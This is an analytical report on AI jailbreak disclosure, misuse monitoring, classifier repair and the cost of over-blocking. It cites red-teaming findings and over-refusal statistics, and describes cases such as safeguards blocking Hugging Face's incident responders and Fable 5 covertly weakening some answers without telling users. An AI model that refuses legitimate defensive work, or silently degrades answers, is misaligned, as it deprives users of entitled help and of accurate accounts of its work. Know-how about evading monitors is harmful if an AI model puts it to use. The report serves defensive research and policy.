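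*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports Anthropic's scale but objects to developers grading their own weaknesses. Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting a serious jailbreak hurts them. In Gleave's experience, companies listen to his organisation's findings but contest their severity. Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to be owned by a standards group such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Its author has a stake too, as a founding member of OWASP's rival scoring project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. The Forum doesn't remove that conflict, because its members include the companies whose models are being scored.

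Capability gain matters a lot in both schemes, and it is the hardest score to measure. Evaluators can test breadth by running the technique on more tasks, and discoverability by searching for the technique online. To measure capability gain, they need to find out what attackers could have achieved without the jailbreak, which usually takes an experiment with people.

### What people achieve with a model's help

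The best experiment so far, published in February 2026, was a randomised laboratory trial in which some novices could use AI models from mid-2025 and the rest could not. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The models therefore appear not to have helped novices finish all the tasks.

A small effect is hard to detect when success rates are this low. For example, groups of 77 and 76 people would give these percentages if four people succeeded in one and five in the other. The 95% range for the effect of AI would then run from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. A 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate, so a result like this makes a huge uplift unlikely but does not rule out a considerable one.

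The trial is good evidence that a model can answer biology questions well without enabling a beginner to do laboratory work. That work takes practical skill, and a beginner may not notice which step went wrong. But the trial's models were more than a year old by late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones. It also doesn't show how much an expert would gain. An expert already has the practical skill and may need a model for only one difficult step, so a jailbreak could help a small skilled group while doing little for most novices. The result can't be carried over to cybersecurity either, because an agent can do much of the work itself there.

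Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, ran a pilot benchmark in which AI models received requests for help with preparing terrorist activity. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that almost a third of the answers gave "meaningful uplift", meaning that assessors judged them useful. The benchmark did not measure whether people with these answers could do more than people with a search engine, so the result is better evidence that safeguards fail than that attacks become easier. It also tested only the models' ordinary guardrails, which may be much weaker for general terrorism than for biological weapons.

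Reports of real misuse concern people who intend harm, but they rarely include a comparison. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosive devices and plan attacks. Some former members also said that they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons. If the report is accurate, it is evidence that a terrorist group thinks jailbreaks are worth learning, but not that a jailbreak has enabled an attack or that the group could make a biological weapon.

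Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, without saying what the criminals gained. The evidence in the South Korean bank raids case is stronger, because CrowdStrike found the attacker's own folders. But the folders don't show how far he would have got with his hacking tool alone, which one would need to know to estimate the uplift.

Criminals use whatever is convenient, so their use of AI doesn't prove that they needed it. The lack of a proven AI-assisted catastrophe doesn't show that jailbreaks add nothing, either. Few people are trying to build weapons of mass destruction, so even a model that doubled their chances might have no visible effect for years. If ten groups a year each had a 0.1% chance of success, doubling that chance would raise the expected number of successes from one in 100 years to one in 50, and a year without a success would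 be almost equally likely in both cases. Most of the evidence about rare, catastrophic attacks will therefore have to come from controlled trials, even though these must use harmless substitutes for the real work.

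## Whether monitoring, repair and reporting make up for jailbreaks that get through

If people will find jailbreaks anyway, as Anthropic and OpenAI expect, the harm depends partly on how long each one keeps working. As a rough guide,

uses before repair = uses per day × (days to detect + days to repair)

If attackers use a jailbreak 20 times a day, and the developer takes 30 days to notice it and four more to fix it, the attackers get 680 uses. Fixing it in one day would reduce that to 620, while noticing it after ten days instead would reduce it to 280. So noticing a jailbreak quickly can matter more than fixing it quickly, though neither helps much when an attacker needs only one answer.

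### Misuse that shows only across many exchanges

A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can't detect a plan spread over several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone might ask about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question is routine for a system administrator, but together they may be preparation for a break-in. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as examples of campaigns that its classifiers can detect only by analysing many requests together.

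Researchers have started to build monitors that connect activity across sessions or accounts. *Magnet* (2026) describes one that tracks what a user has accumulated over separate sessions. It links activity by user ID, so it assumes that the attacker keeps to one account. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) groups related activity from different accounts. When a group reaches a critical threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and judges whether they belong to one campaign. Waiting for the threshold should save a lot of computing, but it also delays this closer review.

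### The trail that a search leaves

People who search for a jailbreak usually fail many times first, and many of those failures are requests that a classifier blocks, which the developer can count. The best evidence that this count is useful comes from AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports AISI's view that, towards the end of that work, developing a universal jailbreak against the whole system set off many moderation flags. Usage monitoring would therefore probably detect a malicious user who tried it, and OpenAI would eventually ban them. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI's testers, so nobody tested this prediction.

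A made-up example shows where such monitoring is strong. Suppose that each blocked request carries a 1% chance of a ban and that a search involves 300 blocked requests. The chance of finishing the search on one account is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Someone who receives the finished jailbreak and triggers only three blocks has a 97% chance of keeping the account. Monitoring is therefore much better at catching people who develop jailbreaks than people who use them.

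Counting blocks also works best when classifiers rarely block honest users. Anthropic's final research system of 2026 refused about one request in 2,000. If those refusals fell at random, a user who sent 1,000 requests would have about one chance in 5,800 of getting five or more, so five would strongly suggest something unusual. In practice, they fall mostly on people such as chemists and security engineers. Fable 5's classifiers divert a request in up to 5% of sessions, so an honest user with 100 sessions could easily have five with a block. The wide safety margin that helps keep jailbreaks narrow also causes more of these blocks, which makes the counts harder to interpret.

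### What bans and stored data add, and what they cost

A ban slows an attacker down, especially if opening a new account requires an identity check. It can also lock out an innocent customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that some attempted misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers.

To find a pattern that develops over weeks, the developer needs records from those weeks. Anthropic had agreed to keep none of some business customers' prompts or answers, but from 9 June 2026, those that wanted Fable 5 had to accept 30 days' retention. Even so, 30 days of records cover at most a third of a 90-day project, unless something in it has already been flagged.

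In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic expected its data retention policy to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. OpenAI didn't, and about a week later its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across exchanges without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers a temporary exemption. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* points out that the reversal came less than three months after the launch. The headline slightly overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gives 30 days as the default retention period, even for Fable 5.2, which joined the list in November.

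| Arrangement | Who holds the data | Who can read a flagged exchange | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default | Anthropic or its cloud partner | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | In force since June 2026 |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses | The customer's staff, if it chooses | Phased introduction from autumn 2026 |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI with keys the customer controls | The customer's staff | Previewed in August 2026 |

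Both newer systems leave more of the investigation to the customer. This works well when a thief is using the customer's account, because the customer wants to know, but less well when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI keeps some power to act in that case because it receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide on enforcement.

A developer that can't read the exchanges also learns less from them. An alert may show that an account is being misused, but the developer needs the prompts to understand how a new jailbreak works. When Anthropic defended its retention rule in June, it said the data allowed it to research and mitigate jailbreaks. Under the newer systems, that research may depend on whether customers agree to share what they find.

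### From one example to a repaired classifier

Once a developer has an example of a jailbreak, it can retrain a classifier to recognise similar ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works with only one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. They had a language model write 1,000 imitations per kind, aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained an input classifier on the imitations and on harmless queries, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

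The retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold on variants it hadn't seen. From a starting rate of 24%, for example, those cuts would leave success rates of about 0.1% and 1.6%. A simpler defence that filtered prompts by patterns in the text also did well on the original attacks but weakened much more on the variants. Writing more imitations of the attacks helped a great deal, while using a more capable model to write them generally helped only a little.

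These results are encouraging, but the test conditions were easy. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the repaired classifier. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which may be the slowest step in practice.

Later work has the same strengths and weaknesses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind it hadn't been trained on. The paper's own system stopped all of them after a median of two updates. It then scored 85% on the kind of data it was first trained on, compared with 80% for Llama Guard after similar updates, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Developers therefore have to check that each repair hasn't damaged the classifier's existing abilities. Two years after Peng's experiment, *GuardrailAgent*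 (2026) still describes defences built around known attacks as slow to cope with new ones.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier at Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, adapts to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. The manual process had taken 40 to 90 hours. These are some of the most detailed repair times from a working product. Staff confirm the threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training dialogues, half of them harmless. Some of the harmless ones share the style or topic of the harmful ones, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block text for its style or topic alone. The system also focuses training on the kind of mistake the current classifier tends to make.

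In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over, or about seven a month, compared with three or four before. But Sangfor employees helped write the paper, some of the threats were new topics, such as gambling, rather than jailbreaks, and timing seems to start only when staff have confirmed a threat.

Sangfor also searches its traffic for threats that nobody has reported. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers and compares it with the ten most similar conversations in the training data:

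novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over those ten

The system groups the most unusual conversations, and staff examine a group once it contains 30 conversations. That threshold is sensible for gambling requests to a bank's chatbot, but someone planning a biological attack might never send 30 similar requests, or might have what they need by the time they do.

Leading AI companies have published much less about how quickly they repair jailbreaks. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 after Amazon's report took at most 18 days, the time between the government's order and the end of the export controls. That period also included reviewing the evidence, so the training itself may have been much quicker. The repair increased false alarms in routine coding, whereas Peng's hardly affected ordinary chats. This is probably because Amazon's technique resembled normal programming work, which makes it harder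 to block without also blocking legitimate requests.

### The test cycles of 2025

AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, spent much of 2025 testing safeguards that the companies changed as results came in. AISI's work on biology with OpenAI began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with roughly weekly meetings. This work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes, some with changes to how it enforced its policies, and others with further classifier training. AISI also found ways for harmful content to enter or leave the product without triggering moderation, which OpenAI fixed by changing its configuration.

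OpenAI reports a repair that took one business day, but for a different kind of problem. CAISI had combined ordinary software flaws in ChatGPT Agent with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. An engineer can often correct a software flaw in one piece of code, and Anthropic notes that such flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows that repairs to safeguards vary a lot in size. Government testers found that hidden instructions could mislead an early classifier, and Anthropic patched the weakness. After the testers developed a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges, the company restructured its safeguards against that whole class of attack. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak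 into an effective universal one, and Anthropic was still using that result to improve its defences when it published the account.

UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) support the companies' descriptions but add no figures. AISI thought OpenAI's safeguards had become substantially stronger, and there is little reason to doubt it. A year later, however, it found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, though this was a newer model and the jailbreaks were in cybersecurity. Repeated testing and repair probably made each system harder to break without making the next one safe.

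### Who can report a jailbreak

Government testers can talk directly to the companies' engineers, but most other people who find a jailbreak can't. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report one. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks, and Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, so they know the system well but would also benefit from some of the changes they want.

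Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, under broad confidentiality agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are resolved, and that OpenAI's terms cover every prompt, answer, finding and communication. Each company grades submissions against criteria that participants can't see. If a jailbreak also works on another company's model, it is unclear whether the finder may warn that company.

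Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. Google's products let users mark a bad answer but not describe the method used to get it. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

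Developers have a good reason for some secrecy, since publishing a jailbreak before it is repaired gives everyone a working attack. If the jailbreak produces help with weapons, publishing the details can be dangerous even after the repair, because the same method may work on another company's model and the answers remain dangerous. This justifies withholding the prompts and answers much more than withholding the fact that a jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would make the same distinction. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and tell governments and other affected developers.

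Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Peng's experiment supports the view that developers can quickly block a known technique, while Anthropic's restructuring in 2025 is closer to the long-term work Google describes. But even if the work is slow, a developer can't start fixing a weakness it hasn't heard about, so Google's argument is a weak reason to refuse reports.

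The two authors also suspect that companies fear creating records that could help prove negligence in court. They point out that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit developers' liability, before backing away from it. That suggests OpenAI worries about liability, but it is only indirect evidence about why any company leaves reports unanswered.

Strict terms can also backfire, because some researchers refuse to sign them and post their findings on X instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate channels that pay well, a finder might sell a jailbreak on the black market. Public claims also tend to go unresolved. When a hacker claimed on X to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't demonstrate a jailbreak of its safety systems, and no independent body was responsible for settling the question.

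### An open channel and a clearinghouse

After Fable 5 was suspended, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The table compares this programme with the weapons bounties and with the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

| | Weapons bounties | Anthropic's cyber programme | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
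| Who can report | Participants the company accepts | Anyone | Users and researchers who pass an identity check |
| Publication | Only with the company's consent | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic | After a limited embargo |
| Warning other developers | Unclear | Allowed | The clearinghouse warns all those affected |
| Who grades severity | The company | Anthropic | The clearinghouse |
| Payment | Yes | None | From participating developers |

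Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because the suspension put it under pressure. That is plausible, but the risks also differ, since a software flaw found by a jailbroken model becomes less dangerous as people patch it, while instructions for a weapon stay dangerous. Anthropic also promised to have a team watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and said it would start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

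The clearinghouse is modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute in the United States. Since 1988, CERT/CC has taken reports of software flaws, arranged repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to engage with it. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement under which members share information about jailbreaks, but the public doesn't know how much they use it.

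The comparison with software has limits, which UK AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre examine in *From bugs to bypasses*. A good software patch removes the flaw, so publishing the details later is fairly safe for anyone who has installed it. A retrained classifier blocks most copies of a jailbreak but may miss variants, so a detailed advisory could help attackers find one that still works. The clearinghouse would also have to decide how long to wait for the slowest developer before publishing, and attackers would have reason to steal its collection of working jailbreaks. It could reduce these problems by publishing only general descriptions, which would still give the public more information than the bounties do.

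### The missing figures

How well monitoring and repair compensate for imperfect safeguards depends mainly on three numbers. Let D be the days before the developer notices a jailbreak, R the days it needs for a repair, and B the days before somebody breaks the repaired system. If attackers have at most one working jailbreak at a time, the share of the time they have one is

(D + R) / (D + R + B)

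Suppose attackers take 24 days to break a system, and the developer then takes 10 days to detect the jailbreak and 2 days to repair the system. Attackers then have a working jailbreak for 12 of every 36 days, or a third of the time. Halving the repair time alone reduces that share only to 31%. Halving the detection time instead reduces it to 23%, and making the repaired system take twice as long to break, with no other change, reduces it to 20%.

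None of the leading developers seems to publish how long it takes to detect or repair jailbreaks. They must know roughly how long their repairs take, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the clearinghouse to publish this for each model, along with the number and severity of jailbreaks. Detection time is harder to measure because a developer can calculate it only for jailbreaks it eventually notices, so its average would leave out the worst cases.

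To measure how soon a repair fails, testers have to attack the repaired system. AISI did this with GPT-5.6 and often succeeded again within hours. If B were half a day for everyone, attackers in the example would have a working jailbreak 96% of the time. Even if the developer noticed and repaired each jailbreak within a day, they would have one for two-thirds of the time. B is probably much longer for ordinary attackers, who lack AISI's access and risk a ban while searching, but nobody has published an estimate.

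## What blocking costs legitimate users

A developer that can't repair its classifiers fast enough can block more requests instead. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many harmless requests the same system blocks. The prototype that survived Anthropic's first bounty, for instance, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

### Thresholds and the safety margin

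A classifier scores each exchange, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Some harmless exchanges score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless exchanges and on 3 for harmful ones. The last column is for a jailbreak that lowers the score of every harmful exchange by 1.

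| Threshold | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges missed | Missed with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts misses to about a seventh but multiplies false positives by about seven. Better training can reduce both errors. If it raised the average score of harmful exchanges from 3 to 4, a threshold of 2 would miss 2.3% of undisguised attacks and still block just 2.3% of harmless exchanges. So when a company announces fewer false positives, it may have improved the classifier, or it may have only raised the threshold and let more attacks through.

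Anthropic's safety margin is in effect a deliberately low blocking threshold, which means that it also blocks requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic accepted the extra false positives on Fable 5 to make the model's other capabilities widely available. It launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and says that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

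### Why Fable 5 blocks penetration testers

The table gives more detail from the list of cyber requests that Anthropic published in July 2026.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other models would miss | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
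| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

Penetration testers fall in the second class because they use the same commands as attackers to break in by unexpected means, give themselves more privileges and move from one machine to the next. Their work is lawful because the system's owner has agreed to it. The prohibited class also includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading detection. Anthropic blocks these because attackers gain much more from them than defenders do.

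The safety margin mostly covers the third class but also covers some of the fourth. Anthropic wants the classifier to block authorised penetration tests, but regards blocked debugging as a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September update, counts as false positives only uses that the company didn't mean to block, so its published figures leave out blocked penetration tests, even when the tester loses a day's work.

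In that update, Anthropic changed its restrictions so that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, the form in which most software is distributed. Defenders usually have the source code of what they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so the type of code helps indicate which of the two is asking. It is an imperfect indicator because attackers can also read open-source code, and some honest researchers study compiled programs.

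### Nine caught, 500 stopped by mistake

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if attackers are rare. Suppose that a service handles one million exchanges, of which ten are malicious. The classifier catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest, which comes to about 500. The share of blocks that are correct is then

9 / (9 + 0.0005 × 999,990) ≈ 0.018

or under 2%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to make about 55 times fewer mistakes on harmless exchanges while still catching nine attacks out of ten.

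Whether this is acceptable depends on what the nine blocks prevent. There are about 56 wrongful blocks for each correct one, so if each wrongful block wastes ten minutes, stopping one malicious exchange takes a little over nine hours of legitimate users' time. If stopping a request about biological weapons lowers the chance of an attack that would kill 100,000 people by one in a million, it saves a tenth of a life on average, which is easily worth nine hours. But if the malicious request was for a routine scan that the attacker can run with a free tool, defenders lose those nine hours to delay the attacker by a few minutes.

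In cybersecurity, a wrongful block can also cause the kind of harm the classifier is meant to prevent, for example by delaying the repair of a flaw that criminals are already using. Wrongful blocks can do similar harm in biology, but more slowly. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Because wrongful blocks may do considerable harm in biology too, the case for strict blocking there rests on how bad the worst outcome could be.

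There is also an argument for blocking cyber requests, because criminals who break into computers are much more common than people trying to build biological weapons. If 1,000 of the million exchanges were malicious instead of ten, the same classifier would catch 900 and wrongly block about 500, so 64% of its blocks would be correct.

The average also doesn't show how wrongful blocks are distributed among users. If security work makes up 1% of the million exchanges and all 500 wrongful blocks fall on it, the system blocks 5% of honest security exchanges. An engineer whose session takes 50 exchanges would then have a 92% chance of being interrupted at least once, if the blocks are independent.

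### How much harmless work Fable 5 blocked

Complaints started as soon as Fable 5 came out. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the model's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). He was otherwise enthusiastic about the model and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the blocks (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but the complaint was common enough for Anthropic to make it a theme of its next release.

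The fix that followed Amazon's report in June caused more false alarms, some of which affected programmers who were debugging, a task Anthropic's own list classes as benign. Anthropic hasn't said how large the increase was. The Decoder notes that users had already found the model too restrictive.

Some of the best independent figures come from tests of Fable 5's abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how the classifiers interfered with these tests in June. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered in Fable 5's place on roughly 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards intervened on about 35%. Another company, Vals AI, reported that the safeguards blocked nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score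 barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Test questions are harder and more technical than ordinary traffic, so these rates don't contradict Anthropic's figure of under 5% of sessions, but they are a better guide to what a scientist would have experienced.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and reported that biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. It had checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If so, about 85% of the earlier biology blocks had stopped requests that the company was willing to answer two months later. The change mostly helped students, doctors and people with everyday health questions. The system still blocks requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic doesn't recommend the model for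 professional biology.

In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this reduction comes from the decision to allow vulnerability searches, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier has become. The comparison is with the "previous safeguards" on Fable 5. If that means the version after the June repair, some of the reduction may only undo false positives that the repair added. However, the system card says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Opus 5.

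### The responders who couldn't use the models

The best-known case of over-blocking involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents, later found to be OpenAI's, broke into its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with frontier models offered through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days.

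Hugging Face doesn't name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, also from DeepLearning.AI, identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable, while Fortune (2026) mentions only an unnamed model from a leading US company. If Fable was one of them, the block contradicted Anthropic's list, published earlier that month, which classes log analysis and incident response as benign. A likely explanation is that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files. An attacker's commands look the same in a defender's log as in an attacker's prompt, so the classifier has to infer from the rest of the conversation that the user only wants to understand them.

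The disclosure is one company's account, and it omits how many requests the staff tried and how much time they lost. I see little reason to doubt the main point, since OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber screening can "also block legitimate defensive work", as Infosecurity Magazine reports. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself, but a smaller firm might have had to go through the log by hand. Verified access would help such a firm only if it had applied before the attack. Hugging Face told the providers about the problem but stressed that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

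### Comparing the price across models

Testers can measure both harmful answers and needless refusals by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) did this with 500 pairs on weapons, terrorism and crime, and tested 26 models. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, such as whether an answer gives specific quantities of the ingredients. Each model received two scores, and lower is better on both. The risk score is the average percentage of these questions to which a panel of three AI judges answered yes. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused.

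| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.6 |

In general, the models that gave less help with dangerous requests also refused more harmless prompts, but the number of extra refusals for a given reduction in risk varied greatly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score was less than 8 points lower than o1's, yet it refused four times as many harmless prompts. Some models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, did poorly on both measures, so a model can frustrate legitimate users without being much safer.

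These models are all old now, and the harmless prompts were fairly easy. For instance, the harmless prompt paired with a request for a nerve agent asks how to make aspirin. A model that refuses such prompts is too cautious, but one that answers them all may still refuse a toxicologist's legitimate questions. Knight and colleagues also left out offensive cybersecurity, partly because they couldn't separate its harmful and legitimate uses well enough to grade answers automatically.

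Later evidence suggests that better classifiers can catch more harmful requests while blocking less legitimate work. In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful cyber examples and blocked less defensive vulnerability work than Fable 5's had. Without the classifiers, the underlying model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The classifier test measured which subjects the classifiers cover, and Anthropic measured resistance to jailbreaks separately. A more useful comparison would show one system's attack success rate at several thresholds, along with the share of legitimate security work blocked at each.

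### Passing the request to a weaker model

A developer can also reduce the harm of each wrongful block by sending the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when it passes Fable 5's blocked requests to an Opus model. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful to an honest user, 500 wrongful blocks do as much harm as 100 outright refusals. Attackers get nothing they couldn't have got by asking the weaker model directly.

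Vals AI's results suggest that this fallback works well for short questions. The 93.18% score on GPQA Diamond includes answers from Opus 4.8, the weaker model, and would have been almost 38 percentage points lower if those questions had been refused. The fallback probably works less well for longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, the completion rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those on which Opus 4.8 took over, though the two groups may not have been equally hard.

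Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* sets out some irritating details of the arrangement. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the old request can then trigger another block. Businesses that use the API get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic also charges for some requests, including in biology, that it blocks before the model has written anything, so a biologist can be charged for a legitimate request blocked by mistake. The charge is meant to discourage organised attacks on the classifiers.

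Falling back to a weaker model helps security professionals least. Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because its classifiers divert nearly all of them to Opus, which has its own safeguards that can block the request again. If Hugging Face's staff did try both Opus and Fable, the weaker model didn't help them.

At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 also gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. But a user who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened can't report the mistake or take the question elsewhere, and may rely on bad work.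 After a day of angry criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised, made the safeguard visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

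## Whether one model's safeguards matter when others are available

Strict blocking is hard to justify if an attacker refused by one model can get the same help from another. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI argues that such an attacker will probably try several models, so security depends largely on the weakest capable models within reach. The substitute may be a hosted model with poor safeguards, such as the two that FAR.AI broke for under $300, or an open-weight model that the attacker can run with no safeguards.

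Suppose a project succeeds with probability S if the best-guarded model helps with it, and with probability W if the attacker has only the substitute. Let j be the chance that the attacker can jailbreak the best-guarded model. An attacker who falls back on the substitute after failing has an overall chance of

W + j × (S − W)

Safeguards change only j, so they can't reduce the attacker's chance below W. Suppose S is 60% and good safeguards cut j from 100% to 5%. If W is 50%, the attacker's chance falls from 60% to 50.5%. If W is 5%, it falls from 60% to about 8%. The same safeguards can therefore help a lot or hardly at all, depending on how good the substitute is.

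Attackers don't always switch models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites Anthropic's disclosure in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, even though capable open-weight models were available. Perhaps they didn't know about the alternatives, lacked the hardware or thought Claude was better. Anthropic could ban and report them because it runs the model itself. FAR.AI also notes that an attacker who tries one hosted service after another may give up, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention to get caught, a risk they wouldn't face when running a downloaded model.

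### What the owner of a copy can leave out

Someone who runs a model on their own computers can leave out the classifiers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, bans and identity checks don't work either, because they require the developer to control access. The user can also undo refusal training by changing the weights, which AISI says is often easy. Researchers were able to tamper with the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* (August 2026). An attacker may not need the skill to do this. CBS News found more than 8,000 listings on Hugging Face for models with their refusals already removed, though many are probably versions of the same few models.

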